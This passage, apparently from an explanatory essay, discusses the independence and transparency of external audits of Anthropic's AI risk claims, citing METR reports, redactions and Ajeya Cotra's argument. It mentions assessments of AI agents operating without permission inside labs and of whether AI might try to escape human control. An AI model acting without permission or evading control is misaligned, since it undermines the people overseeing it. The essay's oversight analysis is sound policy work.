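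But six auditors are few, and they may share blind spots. They also work with the company's permission. Anthropic says evaluators need independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate, but a company that can end the arrangement still has some influence over them. Several teams from different organisations would provide more protection than a larger team from one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

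The public has to take much on trust. METR used its deeper access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason might be safety, commercial advantage or both, and readers can't see enough to tell.

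METR could at least say that redactions had affected the evidence behind its conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms, which is much better than a silent omission. Redactions on this scale also aren't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cases marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

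The redactions in the October assessment matter more because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but nobody outside could see it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

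In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit claims like these. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

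Private auditing is most convincing for questions with definite answers. An auditor with the right logs could establish whether a filter was running during a particular month, or whether a company's account of an incident was complete, and the public would lose little by not seeing the logs. Whether the remaining risk is "low" is a matter of judgment, and other experts need to see much more of the evidence to challenge that judgment. Developers could help them by publishing error rates, descriptions of failed safeguards and the reason for each redaction, while keeping the weights and any working attacks private.
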